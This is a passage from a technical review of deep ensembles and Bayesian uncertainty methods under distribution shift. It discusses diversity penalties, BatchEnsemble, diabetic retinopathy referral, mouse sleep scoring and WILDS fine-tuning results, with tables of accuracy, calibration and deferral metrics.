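With $\gamma=0$ this equals the mean loss of the members, as in ordinary training. A negative $\gamma$ rewards disagreement and a positive one penalises it. They also tried three penalties based on other measures of diversity. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four image datasets. The small networks were LeNet and an eight-layer residual network, and the large ones included the 18-layer residual network common in this literature.

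The table counts ensembles by their accuracy relative to ordinary ensembles:

| Networks | Diversity | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | encouraged | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Small | discouraged | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Large | encouraged | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Large | discouraged | 40 | 78 | 37 |

(A breakdown by penalty in the same paper gives 63 improvements out of 86 for the first row, which does not change the pattern.) The diversity hypothesis predicts the results correctly for small networks but not for large ones, where encouraging disagreement usually hurt and discouraging it usually did no harm. On ImageNet, ensembles of three 18-layer networks had 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.2% at $\gamma=-0.9$. The large CIFAR-10 ensembles followed the same trend on CIFAR-10.1, the set of newly collected photographs.

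The proposed reason is that large networks are right and confident about most inputs. Suppose four members each give the true class a probability of 0.99, so that the ensemble's log loss is 0.01. If training pushes one member down to 0.60, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.11. When every member is already right and confident about an input, disagreement can only raise the loss. Disagreement would help on inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but training can't target those test inputs because they aren't known in advance.

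To check this, Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which members disagreed most after the intervention. An ordinary ensemble had classified most of these images correctly. They also found that about 55% of an ImageNet ensemble's predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and that about 95% of those were right. Small networks make fewer such predictions, so the intervention can do them less harm.

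Their explanation also predicts that the harm from encouraging diversity will disappear in regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When they trained large networks with squared error, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Label smoothing, which keeps networks from becoming so confident during training, reduced the harm in classification without reversing it.

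The case is strong for ordinary images and mild shifts. Heavy corruption could be different, because large networks then make many confident mistakes, so the argument about correct predictions applies to fewer inputs. Abe and colleagues did not test their pushed-apart ensembles on heavily corrupted images. Results from other work are discouraging, though, because function-space repulsion lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and made images from outside the dataset harder to detect.

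The loss equation implies that if penalising disagreement lowers $G$ and the ensemble does no worse, its members must have improved on average. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces variance much as making a network larger does, but they don't test this.

Mixing architectures that perform equally well adds diversity without making the individual members worse. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles of four from existing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. At the same average member loss, ensembles of mixed architectures were slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the best ensembles contained the strongest networks, which disagreed less, and this also held on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on CINIC-10. Four stronger networks are therefore usually a better choice than four more varied ones.

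### Members that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble's design limits diversity because its members share weights and differ only in the vectors that rescale them. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank one, which practically never happens with separately trained matrices.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* measures this effect in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Every averaging method used four members or four forward passes. Mutual information is reported as Jensen–Shannon divergence, another name for the same quantity, and the corrupted images are at the highest corruption strength.

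| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 mutual information | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C log loss | CIFAR-10-C mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | none | 55.8% | 2.545 | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.022 | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.037 | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.176 |

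BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and its scores stayed close to the single network's. Among the averaging methods, those with more disagreement had lower log loss on both kinds of image, but accuracy did not follow the same order. Under corruption, the deep ensemble was less than two points more accurate than the single network, and dropout was level with it within the margin of error. Most of the ensemble's improvement in log loss under corruption came from lower confidence in its mistakes.

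A variant of BatchEnsemble that rescales the convolution filters themselves made the members differ more from one another. On the corrupted images, mutual information rose from 0.008 to 0.039 and log loss fell from 2.357 to 2.266, but accuracy dropped from 54.7% to 52.1%. Each member had also become less certain, which probably explains part of the improvement in log loss.

The same paper also includes a test on MNIST with a small fully connected network. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed, whether the inputs were ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. The paper attributes the better results in the original BatchEnsemble paper mainly to larger networks and longer training.

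Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion on tabular and time-series data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. They compared ten-member ensembles of small networks on five tables and two time series. To create a shift in the tables, they moved the records with the highest and lowest 2.5% of values for two influential features from the training data to the test set.

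On California house prices, scaled between 0 and 1, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had a root-mean-square error of about 0.10 on ordinary data and 0.18 on the shifted set. For dropout and a single network, the error rose from about 0.10 to 0.54. The deep ensemble had a slightly better log loss than BatchEnsemble. On census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, BatchEnsemble was the best method under shift on accuracy and every measure of uncertainty. It also had the lowest log loss on both time series, electricity production and temperature. Several of the remaining comparisons were ties.

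Disagreement does not track these results well. For house prices, a natural measure is the variance of the members' predicted means:

| Method | Disagreement, ordinary data | Disagreement, shifted data | Error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.18 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.54 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.18 |

Under shift, dropout's predictions disagreed with one another more than twice as much as BatchEnsemble's, and its error was three times as high. On the shifted census records, BatchEnsemble scored better than the deep ensemble even though its mutual information was lower (0.009 against 0.031).

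Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the image results were poor because convolutional networks already share weights across the image, which makes it harder for ensemble members to differ from one another. They concede that this can't explain the MNIST result, since that network had no convolutions.

Another possible explanation is the relative size of the members' private vectors. In the house-price network, more than 60% of BatchEnsemble's parameters belong to individual members, compared with roughly 7% in the MNIST network and about 0.4% in the 18-layer residual network. Members with so few parameters of their own may be unable to differ. Blørstad and colleagues found that removing some of the private vectors made their models less reliable, which fits this explanation, but nobody has varied the share of private parameters while holding the data and architecture fixed. They also tried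 to make the members differ by starting the private vectors at right angles to one another, but this brought no benefit.

### Diversity as one ingredient

Laurent and colleagues' comparison of posterior approximations contains the clearest cases of disagreement without good predictions. The first mutual information column is for ordinary test images. The second is for images from other datasets, with house numbers used for CIFAR-100 and textures for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

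| Data | Method | Accuracy | Mutual information, ordinary | Mutual information, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | 69.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace, one mode | 70.7% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 75.9% | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 56.4% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Laplace, one mode | 29.7% | 2.12 | 2.55 |
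| Tiny ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.45 | 1.09 |

On CIFAR-100, networks sampled from a Laplace approximation around one solution disagreed slightly more on ordinary images than separately trained networks did, but their averaged predictions were five percentage points less accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, the sampled networks disagreed far more and their averaged predictions were less than half as accurate, probably because the approximation's Gaussian was much too wide and most of the sampled networks were poor.

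An ensemble therefore needs diversity to outperform its members, but diversity is a poor target in itself. Averaging members that all make the same predictions changes nothing, and BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 comes close to this case. In large classifiers, however, increasing disagreement usually makes the members worse. Random starts are valuable because they produce networks that disagree while each is as good as ordinary training can make it.

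Diversity also explains less about how ensembles perform under distribution shift than about how they perform in general, since Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that ensembles were no more robust than equally accurate single networks.

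## Results on shifts that occur in practice

Most of the shifts so far were artificial, such as blur, which changes one property of an image without changing the correct label. When a hospital or laboratory starts using a network that others trained, several things usually change at once. Sørensen and colleagues trained their sleep-scoring networks on recordings from a single company, and four of their five shifted cohorts came from outside laboratories with different equipment. The electrode for one of the three input channels was also deep in the brain in the training recordings but on the brain's surface in those four cohorts.

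The scorers also changed, from one person for the training recordings to two others for the outside cohorts, and the field has no universally accepted scoring conventions. If one laboratory counts drowsiness as wakefulness and another counts it as sleep, every member of an ensemble trained on the first laboratory's labels learns that laboratory's convention. The members then confidently agree with one another, and averaging their predictions can't correct the mismatch. CIFAR-10-C doesn't test for this problem because it corrupts only the images and keeps the original labels.

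Methods can rank differently on such data depending on whether they are compared by accuracy, calibration or usefulness for deferral. Deferral means passing the cases a model is least sure about to a human expert, so the choice of cases depends only on how the model orders them by uncertainty. An overconfident model can therefore defer well if its mistakes are among its least confident predictions, but a calibrated model that gives every patient the same probability can't do better than deferring patients at random.

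### Retinal photographs from another country

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, trained networks to predict from a retinal photograph whether the disease threatened the patient's sight. They used 35,126 photographs, holding out a fifth for validation, and then tested the networks on photographs from India, taken of a different population with different equipment. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended this work to more methods and a network about ten times as large.

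Both studies measure deferral with a referral curve. They rank the test images by the entropy of the model's prediction, refer the most uncertain share to an expert, and score it on the rest. If images were referred at random, accuracy would stay about the same.

Band and colleagues tested a single network and five approximate Bayesian methods, and also built ensembles of three networks with each. The Bayesian methods were dropout, mean-field variational inference, rank-1 networks, function-space variational inference and radial variational inference. Function-space variational inference compares distributions over a network's outputs instead of its weights. Radial variational inference changes how mean-field variational inference samples weights during training, to make the gradients less noisy.

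The table gives accuracy on the Indian photographs, with calibration error for the 2022 study only:

| Method | 2019, none referred | 2019, half referred | 2022, none referred | 2022, half referred | 2022, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.5% | 77.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 0.13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.6% | 84.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 0.09 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 77.2% | 81.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 0.13 |
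| Deep ensemble | 78.8% | 84.3% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 79.4% | 87.1% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 0.09 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | none | none | 87.0% | 93.7% | 0.06 |
| Ensemble of function-space networks | none | none | 88.9% | 91.1% | 0.07 |
| Ensemble of rank-1 networks | none | none | 88.3% | 93.5% | 0.06 |

In the 2019 study, the ensemble of dropout networks was best at referral, and mean-field variational inference was clearly worse than either dropout or the deep ensemble. The 2022 study tested the same change of country, but the order reversed. Mean-field variational inference gained eight points from referral, while the dropout ensemble gained less than half a point.

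The studies differ in too many details to identify the cause. Filos and colleagues averaged 100 forward passes for dropout, while Band and colleagues averaged five per network. Filos and colleagues also used fewer channels in the mean-field network to offset the extra parameters that the method needs.

In 2022, the function-space ensemble was the most accurate, the mean-field and rank-1 ensembles were the best calibrated, and the mean-field ensemble was the most accurate after half the images had been referred. The plain deep ensemble was close behind on all three measures. All the top methods averaged over several separately trained networks, and the best ones used Bayesian networks as members.

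The standard clinical measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), did not reveal the problem with deferral. AUC here is the probability that a random diseased eye gets a higher predicted risk than a random healthy one. For the single network, it rose from 87.4% on ordinary test images to 92.2% on the Indian ones. Almost every method met the British health service's minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian images, yet only the dropout methods met it on the ordinary ones. But when the single network referred half of the Indian images, its AUC on the rest fell to 80.1%, and at 70% referral to 55.4%, barely better than guessing. At 70% referral, the deep ensemble's AUC fell from 94.2% to 67.4%, while the mean-field ensemble's rose from 93.2% to 94.2%.

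### Disease more severe than any in training

Band and colleagues also trained networks only on eyes with no, mild or moderate disease, then tested them on 3,524 images of severe or more advanced disease. All the test images belong to the diseased class, so accuracy is the share of them that the network detects. A model that classified every eye as diseased would score 100%, so the result is hard to interpret without the score on ordinary images.

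This table pairs each method with an ensemble of three networks trained the same way:

| Method | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, ensemble | Half referred, one network | Half referred, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 87.4% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
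| Mean-field variational inference | 71.5% | 73.5% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| Function-space variational inference | 68.6% | 69.3% | 0.23 | 0.19 | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Radial variational inference | 52.0% | 54.4% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| Rank-1 | 67.5% | 69.7% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 82.6% | 81.6% |

Ensembling improved calibration in every row and raised accuracy by at most 2.4 points. It did not help with deferral, which here means choosing which patients a clinic should refer. Five of the six ensembles did slightly worse at this than a single network, although most of those differences are within experimental error. Better calibration therefore did not mean better deferral in these experiments.

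Dropout clearly performed best on severe disease. A single dropout network detected 12 percentage points more cases than a deep ensemble, which contradicts the ranking from corrupted photographs. The dropout network was also more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary images (90.5% against 89.3%), so it did not detect more cases simply by labeling more eyes as diseased.

Band and colleagues attribute dropout's success at referral partly to its ability to represent uncertainty about the model. The dropout network reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the images, while the single network had to refer almost 20 percentage points more. But the single network misclassified 25.6% of the images and the dropout network only 13.6%. Even if each network had referred only the images it misclassified, the single network would have needed to refer 12 percentage points more. Much of dropout's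 advantage may therefore come from better accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates.

The 2019 study by Filos and colleagues gives better evidence that averaging itself can help referral. They used the same trained networks for the single-network and dropout results, and switched units off at test time only for dropout. On the Indian photographs, dropout was more accurate by 2.1 points without referral and by 6.6 points with half the images referred.

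### Settings chosen with some shifted data

The rankings also depended on how Band and colleagues chose each method's settings. They first used only ordinary validation images, as Ovadia and colleagues had in their study of corrupted data. They then repeated the selection with equal numbers of ordinary and shifted images, scoring each candidate by its accuracy across all referral rates. No network trained on the shifted images.

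On severe disease, the deep ensemble's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.1% and its calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.07. This gain in accuracy is far larger than any from ensembling in the severity experiment. On the Indian photographs, the accuracy of the ensemble of radial variational networks rose from 69.0%, the lowest of any method, to 87.8%. It also became the best calibrated method, with an error of 0.03.

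The experiment changed both the selection score and the data, so part of the improvement may come from the new score. Even so, a published ranking may reflect the selection procedure as much as the methods. A hospital with a small labelled sample of its own patients could gain more by using that sample to choose settings than by switching to another averaging method.

### Sleep stages in mice and rats

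Sørensen and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice, with other mice reserved for validation and testing. Each four-second window needed a label: wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The shifted cohorts were:

- 28 recordings of narcoleptic mice, from the same company as the training data;
- four and six recordings of ordinary mice from two outside laboratories;
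- four recordings of mutant mice from an outside laboratory;
- eight recordings of rats from an outside laboratory.

The experiment used two small networks, each with around a million weights. U-Sleep is entirely convolutional, while CNN-GRU feeds convolutional features into a recurrent layer that processes the signal over time. Nine approximate methods produced the sets of weights whose predictions were averaged. Most came from earlier comparisons, but one, variational gradient descent, gives every weight the same fixed variance and learns only the means. The multi-mode methods had ten members, and MultiSWAG drew 30 networks around each of its ten solutions. The team chose all settings using data from ordinary mice only.

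Their main measure of classification is macro F1. For one sleep stage,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

where TP counts the windows correctly given that label, FP those wrongly given it and FN those wrongly denied it. Macro F1 is the plain average over the three stages, so a rare stage counts as much as a common one. For deferral, the team sorted the $N$ windows from most to least certain and averaged the error rate $r_k$ among the first $k$:

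$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}r_k$$

Lower is better. These are the means over the five shifted cohorts:

| Method | U-Sleep macro F1 | U-Sleep calibration error | U-Sleep AURC | CNN-GRU macro F1 | CNN-GRU calibration error | CNN-GRU AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.0 | 0.077 | 0.054 | 77.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 77.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
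| Last-layer Laplace | 76.0 | 0.077 | 0.054 | 77.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| SWA | 78.0 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 77.2 | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| SWAG | 79.2 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 78.8 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Variational gradient descent | 75.2 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 79.2 | 0.076 | 0.049 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.6 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 77.4 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| SGLD | 80.6 | 0.062 | 0.041 | 78.7 | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.1 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 79.7 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
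| MultiSWA | 82.2 | 0.044 | 0.028 | 77.7 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.5 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 78.9 | 0.072 | 0.048 |

With U-Sleep, all three multi-mode methods beat every single-mode method on all three outcomes, and they halved the deferral error of a single network. With CNN-GRU, only the plain ensemble beat every single-mode method on all three outcomes, and the margins were small. MultiSWA was no better than a single network at calibration or deferral. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that multi-mode methods are consistently more robust under shift, which is too strong for CNN-GRU.

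Last-layer Laplace matched the single network exactly in this table. Its Gaussian over the last layer's weights was probably too narrow to change the predictions, because about 3.5 million labelled windows constrained that one small layer. Temperature scaling also helped little, so correcting overconfidence on ordinary mice does not explain the ensemble's advantage.

SWA yields a single network, so comparing it with a deep ensemble tests the claim by Abe and colleagues that ensembles are no more robust than equally accurate single networks. The SWA version of U-Sleep was 95.3% accurate on ordinary mice and 85.8% on the shifted cohorts, against 95.4% and 89.0% for the deep ensemble. With CNN-GRU, the SWA network was slightly more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary mice (95.4% against 95.1%) but less accurate on the shifted cohorts (85.9% against 88.0%). These two pairs are much weaker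 evidence than the hundreds of image models behind the original claim, and SWA's results varied widely between training runs. Still, both pairs suggest that ensembles can have an advantage under natural shift that their ordinary accuracy does not predict.

### Why the best mean and the best rank disagree

The plain ensemble had the best mean log-likelihood and Brier score under shift for both networks, but MultiSWAG had the best average rank on log-likelihood. The Brier scores here are evidently not divided by the number of classes.

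| Method | U-Sleep log-likelihood | U-Sleep Brier | CNN-GRU log-likelihood | CNN-GRU Brier | Average log-likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.481 | 0.242 | −0.423 | 0.215 | 18.1 |
| SWAG | −0.376 | 0.198 | −0.361 | 0.195 | 9.1 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.299 | 0.162 | −0.347 | 0.187 | 6.2 |
| MultiSWA | −0.315 | 0.166 | −0.382 | 0.209 | 6.8 |
| MultiSWAG | −0.311 | 0.165 | −0.352 | 0.193 | 4.7 |

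Within each cohort, Sørensen and colleagues ranked all 24 models: eleven versions of each network and two older sleep-scoring systems. They then averaged each method's ranks over the cohorts and both networks. Unlike a mean score, a rank doesn't depend on the size of the differences between models.

Suppose method A scores −0.30 in all five cohorts, and method B scores −0.29 in four and −0.40 in the fifth. A has the better mean (−0.300 against −0.312), but B has the better average rank (1.2 against 1.8) because it scores higher in four cohorts. MultiSWAG may likewise have been slightly better in most cohorts and clearly worse in one or two. The paper gives no log-likelihoods for individual cohorts, so this explanation is a guess.

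The mean matters more for avoiding a bad failure in any one laboratory, and the rank matters more for choosing the method most likely to perform best in a new laboratory. The data are too limited to support a firm choice on either basis. Three of the cohorts have six recordings or fewer, and every cohort counts equally, so one recording in a cohort of four has as much influence as seven recordings from narcoleptic mice.

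The margins of error are also too small, because the team estimated them from 100 ensembles drawn from one pool of 20 trained networks, and different ensembles shared many members. Even so, the margins are larger than the differences in mean log-likelihood between the plain ensemble and MultiSWAG, which are 0.012 for U-Sleep and 0.005 for CNN-GRU.

For both networks, SWAG had a better mean log-likelihood than SWA, and MultiSWAG had a better one than MultiSWA. This is evidence that sampling weights around each solution helps under natural shift. But the sampling may mostly have offset harm from averaging the weights, at least for CNN-GRU, where MultiSWA was worse than the plain ensemble.

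### Deferral with a fixed threshold

A referral curve assumes that a clinic can rank all its new patients before deciding whom to refer, but patients arrive one at a time, so the clinic needs an uncertainty threshold in advance. *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022), which studies microscope images of tissue, states that shift can move the whole distribution of uncertainty and that thresholds must be set with training data alone.

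This rule prevents researchers from tuning a threshold on the test data, but the threshold may still work poorly at the new hospital. In the 2022 retinopathy study, most methods were less uncertain about the Indian photographs than about the ordinary test images. When Band and colleagues used entropy to detect the Indian images, the AUROC was 0.38 for the single network and 0.42 for the deep ensemble, both worse than guessing. A threshold meant to refer half the patients would therefore probably refer fewer than half in India. In the sleep study, by contrast, the U-Sleep ensemble's mean entropy rose from 0.18 on ordinary mice to 0.32 on the shifted cohorts, so a fixed threshold would send more windows to a human.

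An expert reviewer may also want to see windows that are ambiguous even to people. Sørensen and colleagues tested whether entropy identified the windows on which the two human scorers disagreed in the four outside cohorts. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 for every method. Averaging, which can reduce a model's own mistakes but not disagreement between scorers, brought no consistent improvement.

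### How far the synthetic ranking carries over

The ensemble's advantage over a single network is most consistent for calibration. A deep ensemble was better calibrated on both retinopathy shifts in the 2022 study and with both sleep-scoring networks. It was also more accurate in three of these four comparisons and equally accurate in the fourth, the one on severe disease. Deferral improved in the same three comparisons but was worse than with a single network on severe disease.

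Deep ensembles' lead over Bayesian methods carries over less reliably to natural shifts. Ensembles beat the single-mode methods on the sleep recordings, and Gustafsson and colleagues found them better than dropout on real street scenes. But dropout did best by a wide margin on severe retinal disease, and ensembles of Bayesian networks did best on the Indian photographs. On flight delays, the Bayesian corrections by He and colleagues also improved on plain ensembles as the shift grew. These results support averaging over several separately trained networks, but they don't settle whether those networks should be ordinary or Bayesian.

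## Results when models start from pretrained weights

Engineers now rarely train a large network from random weights. They usually take a pretrained checkpoint, a set of weights saved from training on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. This removes much of the randomness that deep ensembles depend on. Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint start with the same weights, apart from any new layers, and may end in the same mode if fine-tuning changes those weights little. The ensemble would then require several training runs but cover no more of the posterior than a single-mode approximation.

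Ensembling can still help when networks start from the same pretrained weights, as Gustafsson and colleagues found with ImageNet-pretrained networks that label street scenes. Lafage and colleagues avoided a shared start by pretraining each of their three vision transformers separately, but few users have the resources to do this.

### Six tasks from WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues compared Bayesian methods and ensembles on six tasks from the WILDS collection:

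| Task | What the network predicts | Shifted data | Network | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | wealth of an area in Africa, from satellite images | countries outside the training set | ResNet-18 | correlation with the true value, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower |
| iWildCam | which of 182 animal species a photograph shows | new camera locations | ResNet-50 | macro F1 |
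| FMoW | which of 62 kinds of building or land use a satellite image shows | other years | DenseNet-121 | accuracy in the worst region |
| RxRx1 | which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received | new experimental batches | ResNet-50 | accuracy |
| CivilComments | whether an online comment is toxic | comments that mention particular demographic groups | DistilBERT | accuracy on the worst group |
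| Amazon | the star rating of a product review | new reviewers | DistilBERT | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

They trained the PovertyMap network from scratch and fine-tuned the rest. The fine-tuned image networks started from ImageNet weights with a randomly initialised last layer, and the text networks started from DistilBERT, a compact language model.

The team tested a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, mean-field variational inference, rank-1 networks, IVON and Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several copies of a network together and makes them repel each other. In the fine-tuning tasks, mean-field variational inference, rank-1 networks and IVON treated only the last layer as uncertain. The team also built ensembles of four or five members for most methods, and drew ten samples of the weights per prediction. They tuned settings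 on the ordinary validation data, plus shifted validation data where a task had it.

They left a seventh task, Camelyon17, out of the main comparison because batch normalisation caused much of the loss in accuracy on its shifted images. The network normalised new images with averages from the training images. When they used averages from each test batch instead, the accuracy gap between ordinary and shifted images disappeared.

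### A calibration error with a sign

Written out, the signed version of expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big)$$

Without the absolute value, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the sum is overall accuracy minus average confidence. For example, the single network was right on 70.8% of the shifted wildlife photographs with an average confidence of about 84.8%, so its signed error was −0.140. A model that is overconfident by 0.1 on half its predictions and underconfident by 0.1 on the other half has a signed error of zero, although its ordinary error is 0.1. Seligmann and colleagues therefore report both the signed and the ordinary error. They found that the two were almost always nearly equal in size, because most models were consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident.

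For regression, they take ten confidence levels $\rho_m$ and compare each with the share $p_{\mathrm{obs}}(\rho_m)$ of true values that fall inside the model's interval at that level:

$$\mathrm{sQCE}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_{\mathrm{obs}}(\rho_m)-\rho_m\big)$$

### Ensembles still helped on images

These are the results on shifted data for the three image tasks that used fine-tuning. The FMoW figures are for the worst region.

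| Method | iWildCam macro F1 | iWildCam signed error | FMoW accuracy | FMoW signed error | RxRx1 accuracy | RxRx1 signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.0 | −0.140 | 31.0% | −0.526 | 8.3% | −0.262 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.4 | −0.138 | 30.7% | −0.520 | 8.3% | −0.288 |
| SWAG | 30.2 | −0.117 | 30.8% | −0.500 | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 27.0 | −0.052 | 21.2% | −0.590 | 1.0% | −0.099 |
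| Last-layer variational inference | 28.2 | −0.093 | 30.6% | −0.448 | 3.8% | −0.045 |
| Deep ensemble | 31.2 | −0.015 | 34.2% | −0.271 | 12.2% | −0.061 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 31.6 | −0.008 | 35.3% | −0.253 | 12.1% | −0.073 |
| MultiSWAG | 33.7 | −0.033 | 33.8% | −0.270 | 12.6% | −0.078 |

The plain ensemble gained between three and four points over a single network on every task, and it was far less overconfident. The improvement matters most for the worst FMoW region, where the single network's log loss was 5.44, worse than the 4.13 that comes from giving all 62 classes equal probability. The ensemble's log loss was 3.45, better than that baseline.

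Ensembles of dropout or SWAG networks did slightly better than the plain ensemble, but not in every comparison. MultiSWAG, the ensemble of SWAG networks, was clearly ahead on iWildCam, slightly behind on FMoW accuracy and slightly ahead on RxRx1 accuracy. Its log loss was lower than the plain ensemble's on iWildCam (1.01 against 1.07) and FMoW (3.24 against 3.45), but higher on RxRx1 (5.82 against 5.68).

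Methods that shared more between their components did not get the same benefit. Stein variational gradient descent was no more accurate than a single network on any of the three tasks. Seligmann and colleagues think the repulsion between copies probably pushed them away from the good pretrained weights. Rank-1 networks, whose components affected only the last layer in these experiments, were also no more accurate on the main scores. Fine-tuning each whole network separately was evidently enough to produce useful differences, even from a shared checkpoint.

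Last-layer Laplace failed on two tasks, RxRx1 and FMoW. Raising the number of samples from ten to 100 increased its accuracy on RxRx1 from 1.0% to 6.1%, still below the single network's. On FMoW, its accuracy was only 24.3% even with 1,000 samples.

On PovertyMap, the one task trained from scratch, the correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.52 for the ensemble and 0.49 for the single network, but the margin of error was about 0.07 for both. Calibration differed more, with a signed error of −0.38 for the single network, −0.28 for the ensemble and −0.21 for the rank-1 network, which was the best calibrated.

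### Ensembles did not help on text

The ranking was different on the two DistilBERT tasks, CivilComments and Amazon. The CivilComments figures are for the worst group. For Amazon, the accuracy is for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and the other two scores cover all the shifted reviews.

| Method | CivilComments accuracy | CivilComments signed error | CivilComments log loss | Amazon accuracy | Amazon signed error | Amazon log loss |
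|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | −0.353 | 1.46 | 45.3% | −0.067 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | −0.349 | 1.42 | 45.3% | −0.058 | 0.800 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | −0.417 | 1.39 | 44.7% | −0.019 | 0.789 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 32.6% | −0.412 | 1.36 | 45.1% | −0.012 | 0.780 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | −0.184 | 0.87 | 43.6% | +0.031 | 0.840 |
| MultiSWAG | 42.9% | −0.183 | 0.82 | 44.3% | +0.040 | 0.828 |
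| Last-layer variational inference | 53.7% | −0.361 | 2.19 | 52.7% | −0.154 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of last-layer variational networks | 52.5% | −0.338 | 1.80 | 53.3% | −0.105 | 0.748 |

Ensembles of four or five fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT were no more accurate on the main scores than a single copy. Mean-field variational inference, which had often failed in the 2019 benchmark, gained 11.7 points on one task and 7.4 on the other. Rank-1 networks did about as well.

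But variational inference had a worse log loss than the single network on both tasks because its wrong predictions were so confident. Its gain on CivilComments was also limited to the hardest comments. Across all comments it was 91.8% accurate, against 91.6% for the single network. SWAG had a much better log loss on the worst group, but it was less confident everywhere, and its overall accuracy fell to 87.7%. Assigning a 50% probability to every comment would give a log loss of 0.69 on the worst group, better than every method in the table.

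In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments, ensembling the variational networks on the Amazon dataset cut their log loss from 0.898 to 0.748, the lowest in their table. Their conclusion that ensembles yield no benefit when fine-tuning large transformers is therefore slightly too strong.

They ran several checks on the text results:

- A single network with less weight decay did better on CivilComments but stayed behind variational inference, so weaker regularisation does not explain the whole difference.
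- Dropout and SWAG applied only to the last layer remained far less accurate than variational inference on Amazon, so restricting the uncertainty to that layer is not the reason either.
- Lower dropout rates brought dropout close to the single network's accuracy on CivilComments but never above it.
- The CivilComments networks received 84,000 updates and the iWildCam networks 97,000, so the text networks had not simply trained for much less time.

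The team suspect that the ensemble members started close together and converged to the same mode, but they did not test this. A shared checkpoint can't be the whole explanation, since the image networks also started from one. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for the text tasks and $3\times10^{-5}$ for iWildCam, so with a similar number of updates the text networks may have moved less far from the checkpoint, which may also matter. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, and the team accept that the failure could be specific to that architecture.

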